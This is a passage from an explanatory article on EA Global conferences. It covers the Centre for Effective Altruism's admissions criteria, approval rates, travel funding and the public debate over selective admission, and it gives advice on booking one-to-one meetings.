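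By 2022 CEA was accepting every applicant above a certain bar, so an applicant rejected in 2024 had fallen short of it. An applicant rejected in 2019 may have lost the place to someone similar.

Between 2023 and 2024 the approval rate rose by eight percentage points while applications fell by 14%. The approval rate depends on who applies as well as on CEA's standards, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that CEA lowered its standards to fill the venues. There were 576 fewer applications, 424 fewer refusals and only 152 fewer approvals. The same standards could produce these figures if CEA would have refused most of the people who no longer applied. For example, EA Global's reputation for being hard to get into may have deterred people with weaker applications more than others. CEA suspects that this reputation contributed to the fall in applications, along with less travel support, limited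 marketing and general trends in community building.

The bar for admission moved a little, and CEA suspects that giving EA context less weight for experienced people helped raise the approval rate. At the 2023 rate, it would have approved about 2,635 people in 2024, 287 fewer than it did. The published figures don't show how many of the extra approvals went to experienced people with little EA context.

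The overall approval rate of 84% also overstates students' chances. CEA's Uni Groups Team reported in *Uni Groups Team's quick takes* that about three-quarters of undergraduate applicants were approved in 2024. At the 2025 Bay Area conference, only about half of undergraduates applying for the first time were approved. A student who hopes to get into AI safety and has never been to an EA Global should therefore expect much worse odds than the overall rate.

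### Whether the criteria favour AI safety

CEA says that its admissions process doesn't systematically favour any EA cause and that it has no target for the number of attendees from each. The criteria could still favour AI safety indirectly. CEA doesn't penalise applicants for preferring any of the prominent EA approaches to choosing a cause, but it does scrutinise their reasons. If someone works on a problem that EA doesn't currently prioritise and gives no thoughtful reasons, CEA counts this against them as a possible sign of dogmatism. People who work on AI safety, malaria or farm animals don't have to justify departing from EA's priorities, so the criteria give all the established causes an advantage over the rest.

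AI safety applicants may also have an advantage over applicants from the other established causes, because CEA considers what applicants would gain from the conference. If about 30% of attendees work on AI, as the Friday-evening poll suggested, an AI researcher can name many useful people to meet, while someone in global health may find only a few. The admissions team could apply the same test to both and still find the AI researcher's case stronger. Direct invitations could also favour AI safety if many of the organisations CEA considers relevant work on AI.

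Other parts of the process work against AI safety applicants. The 2019 admissions team wanted people whose skills EA lacked, such as experience in policy or in running non-profits, and counted it against some applicants that their field was crowded. If CEA still thinks this way, it might prefer a malaria specialist to another junior AI researcher. CEA doesn't seem to have published approval rates by cause, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

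Some evidence suggests that the criteria can unintentionally affect groups unequally. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022*, people of colour made up 38% of applicants but 33% of registered attendees. CEA's best guess was that these applicants were newer to EA on average, which might have lowered their approval rate, but it was still investigating.

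### Travel support

In 2022, the cost of travel rarely stopped accepted applicants from attending. CEA offered generous help with flights and accommodation, and told people worried about the cost that "we can most likely fund you". Until late that year, it funded travel to any EA conference that had accepted the applicant.

In December 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on spending for CEA-run events* told people to plan on getting no travel money unless CEA had already approved it. Open Philanthropy had less to give, partly because the stock market had fallen, and more EA projects were competing for grants. A member of the events team guessed that EA Global would give out roughly 10% as much travel money as in 2022.

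Readers worried that late decisions hurt applicants who lived far from the conferences. One wrote that several Australians had applied about 90 days before an EA Global in 2022 but heard back only 30 to 40 days before it, when flights had become much more expensive. Another found that a flight from London to San Francisco cost £400–500 if booked two months ahead but could cost £1,500 or more at shorter notice. Late decisions were mainly a nuisance for these travellers while CEA paid their fares, but could make the trip unaffordable once it stopped. CEA said it was already working on faster decisions, and it introduced a single application for all the 2023 conferences so that people could book earlier.

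CEA decides on travel support separately from admission, so it can admit someone but refuse to fund their travel. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to attend, which was about 30% of all cancellations. Some of them may have meant the price of the ticket, which is $500 by default, although CEA offers cheaper and free ones. For the Bay Area and London conferences alone, CEA refused travel support to 360 people who then didn't attend, though some may have stayed away for other reasons. The two groups may overlap. The staff member who gave the figures guessed that a lack of travel funding kept hundreds of people away.

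That is a lot compared with 2,922 approvals, and it leaves out people who didn't apply because they expected to have to pay their own way. People outside the US and Europe are probably affected most. Many attendees of EAGx conferences in places such as India and Singapore would normally go on to EA Global, but CEA expected fewer to do so in 2023 because of cuts to travel grants.

CEA planned to help more people with travel in 2025. In its announcement for 2026, it describes the support as limited and reserves it for people who couldn't attend without it.

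### Referrals and the rules for 2025 and 2026

CEA wanted 3,500 attendees at its in-person EA Globals in 2025, up from 2,870 in 2024 (both figures count people once for each conference they attend). It thought many people who would clearly meet the bar weren't applying. Personal recommendations, which produced 31% of applications in 2024 (roughly 1,070), were an obvious way to reach them.

EA Global launched a referral programme in 2025. Anyone with an account gets a personal code or link to share with people who might be a good fit. A referral counts towards a reward if CEA accepts the applicant and it is their first EA Global. One referral earns a sticker, five a pin, ten a T-shirt and twenty a hoodie. CEA was particularly interested in people with significant expertise in a relevant field, and in people whom the conference could help towards high-impact work. Referrals could broaden the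 conferences if attendees recommend colleagues from outside EA. But someone who works in AI safety probably knows more AI researchers than malaria specialists, so the programme could also reinforce the existing mix of causes.

One reader said that the small rewards had put them off referring anyone. They cited a study of Israeli daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a small fine. The fine seems to have replaced a sense of obligation with a price. The reader thought that offering a sticker similarly implied that a new attendee was worth about as much as a sticker. The head of the EA Global team replied that CEA valued referrals very highly and meant the rewards as tokens of appreciation, not incentives. The reader would have preferred better prizes, starting with a T-shirt.

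One approval now covers every in-person EA Global in a given year, but people have to reapply each year. They request travel support separately for each event. *Announcing EA Global* set out these rules for 2025, and IvanB announced much the same ones for 2026.

Applicants whom CEA rejects can reapply once the deadline for the next conference has passed, and CEA holds them to the same standard. For example, someone rejected in January 2026 could reapply for London after the San Francisco deadline of 1 February. If rejected again, they could apply for New York after London's deadline of 10 May. The *Opportunities Board* on EA's main website listed the New York deadline as 27 September.

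CEA doesn't seem to have published an overall approval rate for 2025 or 2026. Shortly before the 2026 London deadline, Solar wrote that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume" and encouraged anyone working on or seriously exploring a high-impact problem to apply.

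## The dispute over selective admission

Some people in EA think CEA should let anyone come to EA Global. Their best-known advocate is the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued for this in a September 2022 post called "Open EA Global". According to *EA crossroads?*, the post "caused a big stir" because people disagreed widely about what the conference was for and therefore who should attend.

### Scott Alexander's argument

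Alexander compared the attendance of about 1,500 at the latest EA Global with 10,000 at the last American Psychiatric Association conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS, an academic conference on machine learning. CEA kept EA Global small on purpose, and he thought this was a bad tradeoff.

Alexander's first complaint was that rejection hurts people who care about EA. A friend of his had volunteered at EA Global for several years, until the organisers said they didn't need the friend's help and that the friend wasn't impressive enough to attend. When something went wrong later, the organisers begged the friend to come after all. The friend said no, and looked delighted when telling Alexander about it.

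Alexander also doubted that anyone can reliably pick out promising people. In early 2020, he and the journalist Kelsey Piper spoke to an EA student group full of young people who had planned their careers in detail. At their age, Alexander was teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year and Piper was babysitting in exchange for room and board. He thought he and Piper would have looked like the least promising people there. Selecting people by current ideas of promise might also keep out new ideas. The conversation Alexander remembered best from the 2017 conference was with a recovering alcoholic who wanted to reduce social pressure to drink and didn't fit the usual picture of a gifted young mathematician.

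Alexander himself had stopped applying to the conference. He didn't expect to get much out of it and didn't want to take a place from a student who had dreamed of going for years. When he mentioned this in a group of five people, two others said they had stopped applying for similar reasons.

Defenders of selection had told disappointed applicants that EA Global was only a networking event. Alexander answered that the conference had the movement's name on it, and that people who wanted to learn about EA or see their friends had good reasons to come. He suggested opening the conference but restricting the networking app to the 1,500 most promising applicants. He also proposed that CEA could instead open the main conference and run selective ones on AI and global health.

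Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at the time, replied that the conference exists to make the world better, not to serve the EA community or make its members happy. He added that if a decision disappoints people and also leaves the world worse off, CEA has made a mistake. Alexander accepted the goal and used made-up numbers to estimate how many people rejections might drive away. If CEA rejects 1,000 people a year, 5% of them leave EA out of anger or discouragement, and another 5% drift away who would have stayed after a good weekend at the conference, EA loses 100 people. CEA has since published figures that imply about 1,440 rejections in 2022 and 538 in 2024, so at his rates the losses would be 144 and 54. Nathan said an internal report had found a real but relatively small discouraging effect on rejected applicants. CEA worried more about people who never applied.

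Nathan also told Alexander that he wouldn't have taken anyone's place, since CEA admitted everyone above a fixed bar. This surprised many readers. In its acceptance email, CEA asked people who couldn't come to say so, so that it could give their spot to someone else, and on its website it attributed most rejections to limited space. Nathan said that both texts were out of date and changed them. One reader with experience of hiring committees still doubted that CEA could ignore space entirely. The reader said that committees agree on the best and worst candidates, and that the cases in between depend on circumstances. Another reader had a speaker's badge from 2018 but hadn't applied for years, because discussion of EA Global had made rejection seem certain.

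### Constance Li's three applications

Alexander had illustrated his post with an anonymous comment from someone CEA had rejected. The commenter was Constance Li, a physician (not Angelina Li, who worked on the conference programme). On 23 September 2022, Constance Li published a long account of her case under her own name.

Li discovered EA in 2010, when Peter Singer spoke at her university. She ran a campaign for cage-free eggs in its dining halls, which she says has since shifted more than $2 million of spending. She became a doctor because people in EA at the time recommended "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. Medical training left her little time for the movement, but an online EAGx in late 2021 made her want to return.

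CEA rejected Li's application for London that winter. She hadn't put much effort into it because she assumed it was a formality. She applied for Washington in April 2022 and heard nothing for four months. On 15 August Amy Labenz of CEA, who had seen Li's comment on Facebook, spent more than an hour on a call with her. CEA rejected her application a week later. Li had by then started going to EA events in New York, and she spent two hours on a third application. In it she described the egg campaign, her fast-growing medical practice and her plans to fund and run projects for animals. A friend recommended her to the admissions team. CEA rejected her again on 13 September and declined to give feedback.

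Li thought the idea of a fixed bar made rejection worse. If everyone above the bar gets in, applicants will find it hard not to see rejection as a judgment of their worth, even if CEA tells them not to take it personally. She also thought CEA was using a poor measure of the harm when it looked at whether rejected people reapplied. The form fills in old answers automatically, so someone can reapply in minutes while growing more disillusioned each time.

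She proposed that reviewers tag each rejection with a reason, so that an assistant could send a suitable template. For example, someone who hadn't understood EA's ideas would get a link to an introductory handbook, and someone with few contacts would hear about local groups. She also wanted CEA to survey rejected applicants, publish its rejection rates and the internal report, and let outsiders audit a random sample of decisions.

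Labenz replied that she had explained the initial rejection on the call and that the post didn't reflect what she had said. She had recommended an EAGx instead. CEA doesn't discuss applications in public, and Labenz worried that detailed guidance would help people game the system. Li agreed that Labenz had given a distinct reason, which Li didn't reveal, but she didn't trust that it was the only reason or a good one. Li had also feared a bias against animal welfare, which Labenz denied. Readers who looked at the application disagreed about whether it should have been accepted.

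Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CEA misjudged Li. The case is better evidence that explaining a decision can fail to win trust, since Li, a committed applicant, still didn't trust the decision after an hour with the head of the events team. Clearer messages may not prevent the worst harm either. Another reader wrote that being rejected from the 2020 San Francisco conference, along with other rejections in EA, had contributed to two and a half years of depression. The conference's rejection email had explained that many dedicated people might not get in because there were so many applicants.

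That November, Labenz (2022) set out CEA's position in *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*. She wrote that CEA receives thousands of applications and often has no constructive feedback to give, and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about many of the decisions. She called people who donate while working in all kinds of jobs the historical "lifeblood of EA", but said that EA Global was mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. This might partly explain Li's difficulties, although by her third application she wanted to move from earning to give into direct work. CEA also planned to take less part in public arguments about its programmes. A critic who replied to Labenz thought this made CEA even less transparent, and added that if CEA didn't want the community to steer it, it should consider putting its own name on its conferences.

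Li did get into an EA Global, in Boston in 2024, and by then she had also begun to organise her own conferences. She co-founded Hive, a community for animal advocates, and founded AI for Animals, now called Sentient Futures, which works on making AI go well for animals and possibly for conscious machines. According to Li's *AI for Animals 2025 Bay Area Retrospective* (2025), nearly 550 people took part in its hybrid conference at Berkeley in March 2025, which she and two other volunteers led on a budget of $74,000. Sentient Futures then scheduled a Bay Area summit for February 2026, on the weekend before EA Global (*AI, Animals and Digital Minds NYC 2025 Retrospective*).

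Her career since 2022 supports Alexander's point that promise is hard to spot. But CEA was judging whether she suited one conference, and the rejections didn't prevent that career.

### Why CEA wants a selective conference

CEA's main argument, as Nathan put it, is that some of the senior people whom other attendees most want to meet would be less eager to come if the event were less selective. He said they rarely say so in public because it sounds elitist. He also thought newcomers gain less from private meetings until they know the basics, just as he should learn how machine learning works before going to a machine learning conference.

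Alexander didn't see how extra people would hurt, since an expert on plant-based meat at EA Global is already surrounded by AI researchers, epidemiologists and journalists, and has to plan conversations carefully to meet anyone relevant. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed after attending his first EA Global, in Washington that September. He was impressed by the one-to-one meetings, office hours and informal gatherings, and thought they would have worked just as well with more people who were merely curious.

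Nathan answered that many good conversations happen by chance. This is a fair point about lunches and meetups, where attendees can't choose who sits next to them, but it matters much less for meetings that people book in advance. When CEA asked attendees of the 2022 San Francisco conference about its size, 34% wanted more people, 53% wanted the same number and 14% wanted fewer. Nathan noted that CEA had asked only people who got in.

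A similar argument had followed the London conference of October 2021. CEA doubled the size of the in-person event at short notice and estimated that this added about 3,900 connections. An experienced attendee objected that CEA was counting connections without checking whether they had useful results. The attendee imagined a conference with only two kinds of people, juniors looking for opportunities and seniors offering them. If 100 seniors each have time to meet ten juniors, then 400 juniors get an average of 2.5 such meetings each, but 800 juniors get only 1.25. The total number of connections still rises because juniors also meet one another, but the number with seniors stays the same. The seniors may find better matches in the larger group, or may waste time searching for them.

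The critic had found the average participant noticeably less promising than in earlier years, but admitted that this might be partly because the critic had become more senior. Another reader replied that a conference can be worth expanding even if the average quality of participants falls. If it grows from 500 people to 1,000, the 500 newcomers may gain more than the original 500 lose.

CEA said about 80% of attendees reported an important professional connection, such as a possible job, funder or collaborator, about the same share as at previous conferences. This is decent evidence against serious dilution, especially since 74% of in-person attendees answered the survey. But attendees were guessing which connections would matter, and CEA agreed that it needed to find out what those connections led to.

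Later conferences also suggest that size alone does little damage. At London in 2025, the largest EA Global until then, attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 9.07 out of 10 on average. *A reflection on EA Global London* calls this the highest score ever for an EA Global, although in-person attendees at London in 2021 had given 9.1. CEA's progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*, says only that satisfaction was the highest in four years, and adds that CEA didn't lower the admissions bar. So the conference can grow with a bar in place, but these results don't show what would happen without one. The survey also misses senior people who have stopped coming.

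### Race and gender

The Centre for Effective Altruism published figures on race and gender at the three EA Globals of 2022.

| | Applicants | Registered attendees | Speakers and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | 35% | 33% | 43% |
| People of colour | 38% | 33% | 28% |

CEA approved about 76% of applicants that year. If everyone it approved had registered, the table would imply approval rates of about 66% for people of colour and 82% for everyone else, and about 72% for women and non-binary people and 78% for men. But not everyone registers, and travel costs or visa problems may have kept a larger share of people of colour from registering after CEA approved them. The real gap in approval rates between people of colour and everyone else could therefore be much smaller than 16 percentage points.

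CEA guessed that applicants of colour were newer to EA. If so, reviewers may have treated everyone alike, but the criterion of EA context would still have disadvantaged people the movement had reached late. Comparing approval rates among applicants with similar experience and involvement in EA would help distinguish this effect from reviewer bias, though it wouldn't cover people who never applied.

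The category is also very broad. One reader pointed out that 24% of attendees were Asian, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black, so the 33% total combines groups of very different sizes. Assistants had sorted attendees' free-text answers by hand, which made finer comparisons less reliable.

Attendees reported similar experiences across gender and race. Women and non-binary people gave the conference 4.46 out of 5 for making them feel welcome, and men gave it 4.56. CEA found no statistically significant difference by race. It noticed for the first time that people of colour made up a smaller share of speakers than of applicants. The admissions bar did not cause this gap, because CEA chooses speakers by invitation.

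### What would happen if CEA admitted everyone

After CEA revealed in December 2024 that it had approved 84% of that year's applicants, Alexander asked why it didn't admit everyone except those who were an extremely poor fit. CEA also believed that its reputation for selectivity was putting off people it wanted. Admitting nearly everyone would attract them, and the only drawback might be letting in the 16% whom CEA currently rejects. He acknowledged that the new applicants this attracted might be much worse than the current ones.

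CEA expected less selective admission to draw many more applications from people it would otherwise reject, and wasn't sure that enough suitable people would come to make up for them. It worried that if the average attendee became less relevant, people might mingle less and senior professionals might gradually stop coming.

A calculation with invented numbers of newcomers shows how much the result depends on who the newcomers are. It assumes that the 2,922 applicants CEA approved in 2024 were suitable and that the 538 it refused were not.

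| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in 2024 | 2,922 | 538 | 84% |
| Open door, with 300 suitable newcomers | 3,222 | 538 | 86% |
| Open door, with 300 suitable and 1,500 unsuitable newcomers | 3,222 | 2,038 | 61% |

If 300 suitable newcomers came, more than about 55 unsuitable ones would be enough to lower the share of suitable people below 84%. Even 86% would be a decline for the people inside the venue, since CEA judges everyone it now admits to be suitable. At 61%, a stranger at lunch would be suitable about six times in ten.

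That might still be a good trade. The open conference has 10% more suitable people, so they benefit more in total unless the average benefit to each of them falls by more than about 9%. This leaves out what the other attendees gain and the cost of hosting them. CEA subsidises each place, so admitting 2,338 more people would require much more funding or higher ticket prices. The calculation also assumes that CEA's reviewers can tell who is suitable, which Alexander doubts. If they are often wrong, many of the people they reject would be worth meeting.

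There is little evidence on how many unsuitable people would apply. When CEA's Uni Groups Team publicised acceptance rates for students, it warned that telling many people about a high rate might attract applicants with no knowledge of EA and bring the rate down. Outreach can change the number of applicants quickly. Applications to EAGxAmsterdam rose from 570 in 2024 to 906 in 2025 after the organisers invested in professional marketing (*EAGxAmsterdam 2025*), but these figures don't measure the quality of the applications.

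CEA may already have data that would partly answer this question. It published the 84% figure just before the 2025 conferences, and Solar has since told people that the bar is lower than they often assume. If CEA kept its standards constant, a sharp fall in the approval rate for 2025 and 2026 would support its fears, while a steady rate would support Alexander's view. The comparison would be imperfect because CEA also introduced referrals and recruited more actively.

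A trial would be more convincing. CEA could open one conference to everyone but have reviewers score the applications as usual. It could then ask attendees which meetings had been useful, compare the results for people above and below the usual bar, and check whether senior attendees returned the following year. A smaller trial would admit a random half of the applicants just below the bar. CEA doesn't seem to have tried either.

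### AI safety researchers outside the movement

A researcher may worry about dangerous AI systems without sharing EA's outlook or wanting to compare AI with malaria, and may find it odd that a conference application asks about EA's ideas. In the discussion under *Who's interested in an EA unconference style virtual convening*, one person who had long been on the edges of the movement made a similar complaint, saying that some of the questions felt more like a demand to prove fidelity to EA than an attempt to screen out troublemakers or get a range of perspectives.

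CEA's staff say an applicant who knows little about EA principles can still do well by reasoning clearly about their plans. But CEA withholds some details of what it looks for, and a musician who commented on this doubted that publishing them would do harm. Music schools can publish what they expect at an audition, because preparing for one is almost the same as becoming a better musician. The comparison works well for EA's ideas, since an applicant who studies them to get in will have learned them, but less well for career plans, which people can invent.

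The form can also fail to show technical ability. CEA rejected one reader's friend, who had seemed certain to become a top AI safety engineer. The reader blamed the rejection on how hard it is to show this kind of potential in an application.

Since 2024, CEA has given less weight to EA context when assessing experienced applicants, which should help a senior security engineer or a government official who works on AI. The change also addresses part of Yglesias's criticism. He had heard that CEA turned down fairly important people in Washington because they were curious about EA but not committed to it. Another reader had asked him whether it would be harmful if such people came and had a bad time, perhaps because the event was weirder than they expected. That possibility is a weak reason to refuse them, and CEA could tell them what to expect instead.

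The change is much less helpful to a doctoral student who does excellent work on AI but has a short CV and no interest in EA. It also can't help researchers who never apply because they don't want to attend an EA event.

### Proposals short of an open door

Some critics would keep selective admission but change the conference's name. *EA crossroads?* suggests something like "EA Careers Conference" or "EA Direct Work Conference", and Li proposed "CEA Global". Nathan agreed in 2022 that a new name might be a good idea, but CEA has kept the old one. A narrower name would have few downsides and might make rejection feel less like exclusion from the movement, but it wouldn't help rejected applicants who had hoped to meet employers.

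A marketing specialist whom CEA had rejected from EA Global, and who had also failed to get into an EAGx, proposed letting members vouch for one another. The specialist also wanted CEA to stop calling the form an "application", make recorded talks easier to find so that people could take part without attending, and stop encouraging everyone to apply to selective events, because this leads to more rejections. CEA has since encouraged everyone to apply, which is easier to defend now that most applicants get in.

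*Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* describes a different system, in which an organiser accepted the first 20 applicants who met a minimum standard. This avoids ranking applicants, and anyone who applies too late knows that timing was the reason they were rejected. EA Global has had room for everyone who met its standard, so applicants rejected there can't attribute it to applying late.

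CEA has made some of the changes its critics asked for. It now publishes examples of strong and weak applications, and in 2024 it released the approval rates that Li had wanted. One reader who had criticised the secrecy was happy to see them, while another called the high rate "a real spit in the face" to people CEA had rejected.

EA Global directs newcomers to EAGx events, but these aren't fully open either. Across 2024 and 2025, they accepted about 76% of first-time undergraduate applicants, compared with about half at the 2025 Bay Area EA Global. CEA doesn't seem to have published its internal report on the downsides of rejection.

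## How attendees meet: one-to-ones, meetups and side events

Most EA Global attendees plan the weekend around one-to-ones, private meetings that usually last 25 to 30 minutes. In its San Francisco attendee guide, EA Global (2022) said these were often a better use of the conference than the talks, and told people not to feel pressured to attend lots of sessions. The emphasis on meetings tends to surprise first-time attendees, who often say afterwards that they wish they had booked more in advance.

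### From profile to follow-up

Attendees get access to Swapcard, the conference app, one or two weeks before the event. They first write a profile describing what they do, what they want to talk about and what they can offer. For example, a former civil servant might offer advice on government jobs and ask to meet people who work on AI regulation.

Attendees next look for people to meet. The app's search is clumsy, so it is usually easier to filter a spreadsheet of attendees by cause, expertise or keyword. They then send a request through the app with a time, a meeting point and a short message. If the other person accepts, the meeting goes into both calendars. A pending request blocks that slot in the sender's schedule, so ignoring it can waste half an hour of the sender's time.

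Whoever wanted help is mostly responsible for following up. One busy attendee quoted in *How to best prepare to EAG* doesn't remember meetings afterwards and relies on the other person to write. The procedure hasn't changed much. When Swapcard opened for London in 2026, EA Switzerland's *Office Hours* (2026) invited people to an online preparation session.

### Writing to a busy researcher

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, gets more meeting requests at conferences than he has time for. In *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, Nanda and Jemima (2025) explain that busy recipients try to guess how much good a meeting would do, so a message should include only what helps them guess. Nanda and Jemima recommend a sentence or two on the sender's background, one to three pieces of evidence of the sender's potential, a short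 account of the help they want and at least one concrete question. The sender should also say why they are asking this particular person, unless it is obvious.

One of their sample messages is from an undergraduate in Texas with a summer internship at Microsoft. The student has replicated a paper on how language models refuse requests, tried the method on other concepts, and blogged about the successes and failures. The student wants to build on one of Nanda's papers and asks which of two techniques for examining a model's internals would suit the project. Nanda could tell within seconds that the student finishes projects and that he himself is the right person to answer the question.

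The other sample is from a software engineer who dropped out of university to join a startup and keeps failing at the CV stage. The engineer has little experience of machine learning but once spent about two weeks setting up a system that handled requests 30% faster. Nanda and Jemima would count that as evidence even though it isn't a standard credential. They admit that writing this way can feel like bragging and that their advice may make some readers feel like impostors. They encourage these readers to write anyway, and to contact a mix of more and less busy people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave similar advice about emails, saying they should be brief and put the key information first because the reader is busy and may stop at any point.

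Other people recommend much less effort. *5-Minute Advice for EA Global* says one-to-ones are ten times as important as talks and suggests pasting a one-line request to 20 people. This may work well with other newcomers, but it is a poor way to reach anyone in demand. *Tips for asking people for things* describes a conference where its author got enough requests to fill nearly all their free time, and declined most of them because they were too vague to judge.

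### One newcomer's 47 meetings

*Numerical Breakdown of 47 1-on-1s as an EAG First-Timer* is an unusually detailed record of one attendee's weekend at the 2023 Boston conference. The author was volunteering for StakeOut.AI, a new AI safety non-profit, and wanted experts to look for flaws in its strategy. They started messaging people a week before the conference and had 28 meetings booked by the Wednesday.

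The author wrote to 93 people, of whom 68 replied, and 13 others wrote to the author first. These 106 conversations led to 43 booked meetings. The author also had about four informal one-to-ones and arranged about seven calls for after the conference. Since most meetings lasted 25 to 30 minutes, the booked ones alone must have taken around 20 hours. The author estimated that at least 80% of the one-to-ones had helped them or the non-profit, but made this estimate only days after the conference, before sorting through their notes.

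For the weekend, the author took an overnight flight, slept on other people's sofas for two of the four nights, had conference snacks and meal-replacement drinks for dinner, and planned bathroom breaks around back-to-back meetings. They went home with a cough but said they would do it again. A reader cautioned that the advice might not suit most people because of the risk of burnout.

An attendee at New York in 2025 had been told beforehand that four to ten meetings was typical and that 30 was amazing but very tiring. This person had only seven and found it much more relaxed, but met fewer people and came away with fewer ideas to act on than at other conferences, and thought more meetings would have made the weekend more valuable. Ochotnicka (2026), in *My First EAG Experience*, advises newcomers to book a lot of one-to-ones and to volunteer. She came to London with 17 years of technical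 and management experience and had taken four courses with BlueDot, which teaches AI safety.

### Meetups, office hours and fairs

Attendees can also meet people without booking. Meetups bring together people who share an interest, such as AI safety, or a home region. They often consist of short conversations in pairs, with frequent changes of partner. Two people who get on well can book a one-to-one for later. Office hours are useful for anyone with a single question. At the organisation fair, attendees can talk to staff of groups that may be hiring, including those whose staff had no free slots on Swapcard.

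The Boston first-timer spent most of the conference in booked meetings, but 16 of the 59 conversations that seemed worth taking notes on came from meetups, the fair, office hours and unofficial events nearby. At 20:55 one evening, someone at the fair recommended a person to talk to. The first-timer wrote to that person, mentioned the recommendation, and arranged a meeting for 21:30.

These formats work less well when experienced attendees fill their schedules with one-to-ones. Newcomers at a speed-meeting session then mostly meet other newcomers, which gives experienced people even less reason to come. Organisers have tried to make room for casual conversation. One organiser in the *EA Global and EAGx megathread* favoured areas marked "no 1-1 meetings". EAGxRotterdam had such an area, with comfortable sofas right next to the food, and it was almost always full. An attendee at EAGxBerlin held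 "unofficial office hours" by writing their name on a piece of paper and sitting in one place.

### Why CEA favours meetings over talks

CEA puts meetings first mainly because attendees say they value meetings most. It repeated this reason in *EA Connect 2025* (2025), its announcement of a large online conference.

At CEA's request, SEADS, a group of data scientists in the Swiss EA community, analysed surveys from EA Global, EAGx and online events to find which answers best predicted how likely attendees were to recommend the event. The analysis covers 2018 to 2020 because the 2016 and 2017 surveys were too different to include. SEADS sorted the other questions into three groups: community (such as feeling welcome and the number of new connections), content (such as the quality of talks) and logistics (such as food). Community answers were the best predictors at the London conferences in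 2018 and 2019 and at the three EAGx conferences of 2019.

SEADS noted that this is a correlation. Making more connections may lead people to recommend a conference, but people who enjoyed the weekend for other reasons may also remember everyone as more welcoming. The correlation was also weak, as the models explained only 13 to 21% of the variation in recommendation scores.

The findings also depend heavily on which question is used. The surveys for in-person events included a question about satisfaction, which CEA had expected to track willingness to recommend, but the two were not well correlated. The models explained satisfaction better than willingness to recommend (31 to 53% of the variation), and talks and logistics predicted it relatively well. At the 2019 EAGx events, community came a distant third. If CEA had relied on satisfaction instead, the same surveys would have supported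 improving the talks and food.

At EA Global's first online conference, in March 2020, attendees' answers about content were the best predictor even of recommendation scores. CEA had organised the event at very short notice, and attendees talked through Slack and other apps instead of face to face, so they may have had little besides the content to judge. When an online EAGx that June added an icebreaker session and more moderators, answers about community became the best predictors again. SEADS concluded that organisers of in-person events should put a little more effort into networking and making people feel welcome, but called its evidence mixed.

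SEADS also tested whether some groups had more trouble meeting people. At the March 2020 event, it found no significant difference by gender, ethnicity or age in new contacts or meaningful one-to-ones, which surprised CEA. But only about 120 respondents gave their gender, and one reader asked whether the sample was too small to show a difference.

### The case for talks

*EAG talks are underrated IMO* argues that most people should consider going to more than one talk, especially if they have been in EA for a while and already know many people. The author had spent earlier conferences in one-to-ones for work and was surprised by how good the talks were, though their quality varied somewhat.

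The usual reason for skipping talks is that CEA records most of them. One commenter guessed that people who plan to watch a talk later fail to do so more than 90% of the time. Another watches the recordings and prefers them because it is easy to speed them up or give up on a bad one. An academic who had been to more than 100 scientific conferences pointed out that a well-attended talk gives strangers something to discuss and speakers a reason to prepare properly.

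The harshest critic of one-to-ones commented on *Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls at EA Global/x*, a post by a member of CEA's community health team. At the February 2024 conference, the critic had watched Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, debate EA with Alexander Berger, head of Open Philanthropy. The room wasn't full because most attendees were in meetings, which the critic thought were almost certain to be duller. The critic also disliked not being able to greet an old friend who was in a one-to-one, or leave a 25-minute meeting after two minutes. *Death to 1 on 1s* argues that fixed slots also make people rank one another and race to meet the most successful.

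Several readers replied that their one-to-ones had been warm and fun, and one said that many people benefit from a time limit. Another asked why the critic couldn't just book fewer meetings. The critic answered that one person can't opt out of the norms that everyone else's meetings create. This is a good answer, but it supports protecting a few big sessions from competition more than abandoning one-to-ones. A newcomer with no contacts can't count on meeting the right people by chance, and even the post in favour of talks recommends meetings for newcomers.

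### Many juniors, few seniors

Far more people are looking for advice, jobs and grants than can offer them. This shortage led CEA to ration meetings openly at EA Connect, the online conference of December 2025. Two weeks beforehand, CEA had more than 3,000 registrations, expected more than 1,500 newcomers and had recruited about 120 mentors. Newcomers could message anyone but could request meetings only with mentors. People previously accepted to an EA Global or EAGx could book meetings with one another and with any newcomer. CEA cut mentor meetings to 15 minutes and warned that some newcomers still might not get one. If 1,500 newcomers had each wanted a meeting, every mentor would have needed to hold 12 or 13, taking just over three hours without breaks.

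EA Global has no such tiers, so senior people choose for themselves whom to meet. If 30% of attendees at EA Global London 2025 worked on AI, as in a Friday-evening poll at another conference, there were about 480 of them. A researcher who held 20 one-to-ones could have met about 4% of this group. A good message can therefore help the sender a lot, but mostly by getting them a meeting that someone else would have had. More people can meet senior attendees only if those attendees take more meetings, shorten them or see several people at once, as they do in office hours.

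### Strain, conduct and power

Taking on more meetings can make them worse. *Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls*, by a member of the community health team, reports a slight rise in complaints about one-to-ones the year before, though complaints were few and the great majority of meetings went well. Problems tended to come up towards the end of a conference, when people were tired. One attendee described a mentor who was condescending and used her phone while the attendee was talking. Another got mostly useful criticism of a project, but it was delivered so aggressively that the attendee needed about half an hour to recover.

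*Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls at EA Global/x* suggests that a bored or snappy response may hurt more when it comes from someone senior, because a newcomer who gets it from several experts may feel rejected by EA as a whole. Its author thinks it is better to give advice in ten meetings while a bit tired than in six while fresh, but if someone taking ten meetings is sometimes far too harsh, six may be better. The author is less sure whether an impatient expert should decline a meeting, since the team hears complaints about bad meetings much more often than about meetings that never happened.

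The advice for the more experienced person is to ask questions before giving an opinion, to criticise the plan rather than the person, and to avoid pushing anyone towards a different career. The other person may have reasons they don't want to share. Someone who is exhausted should say so or offer a call after the conference. The San Francisco venue in 2022 had a nap room and a quiet working room.

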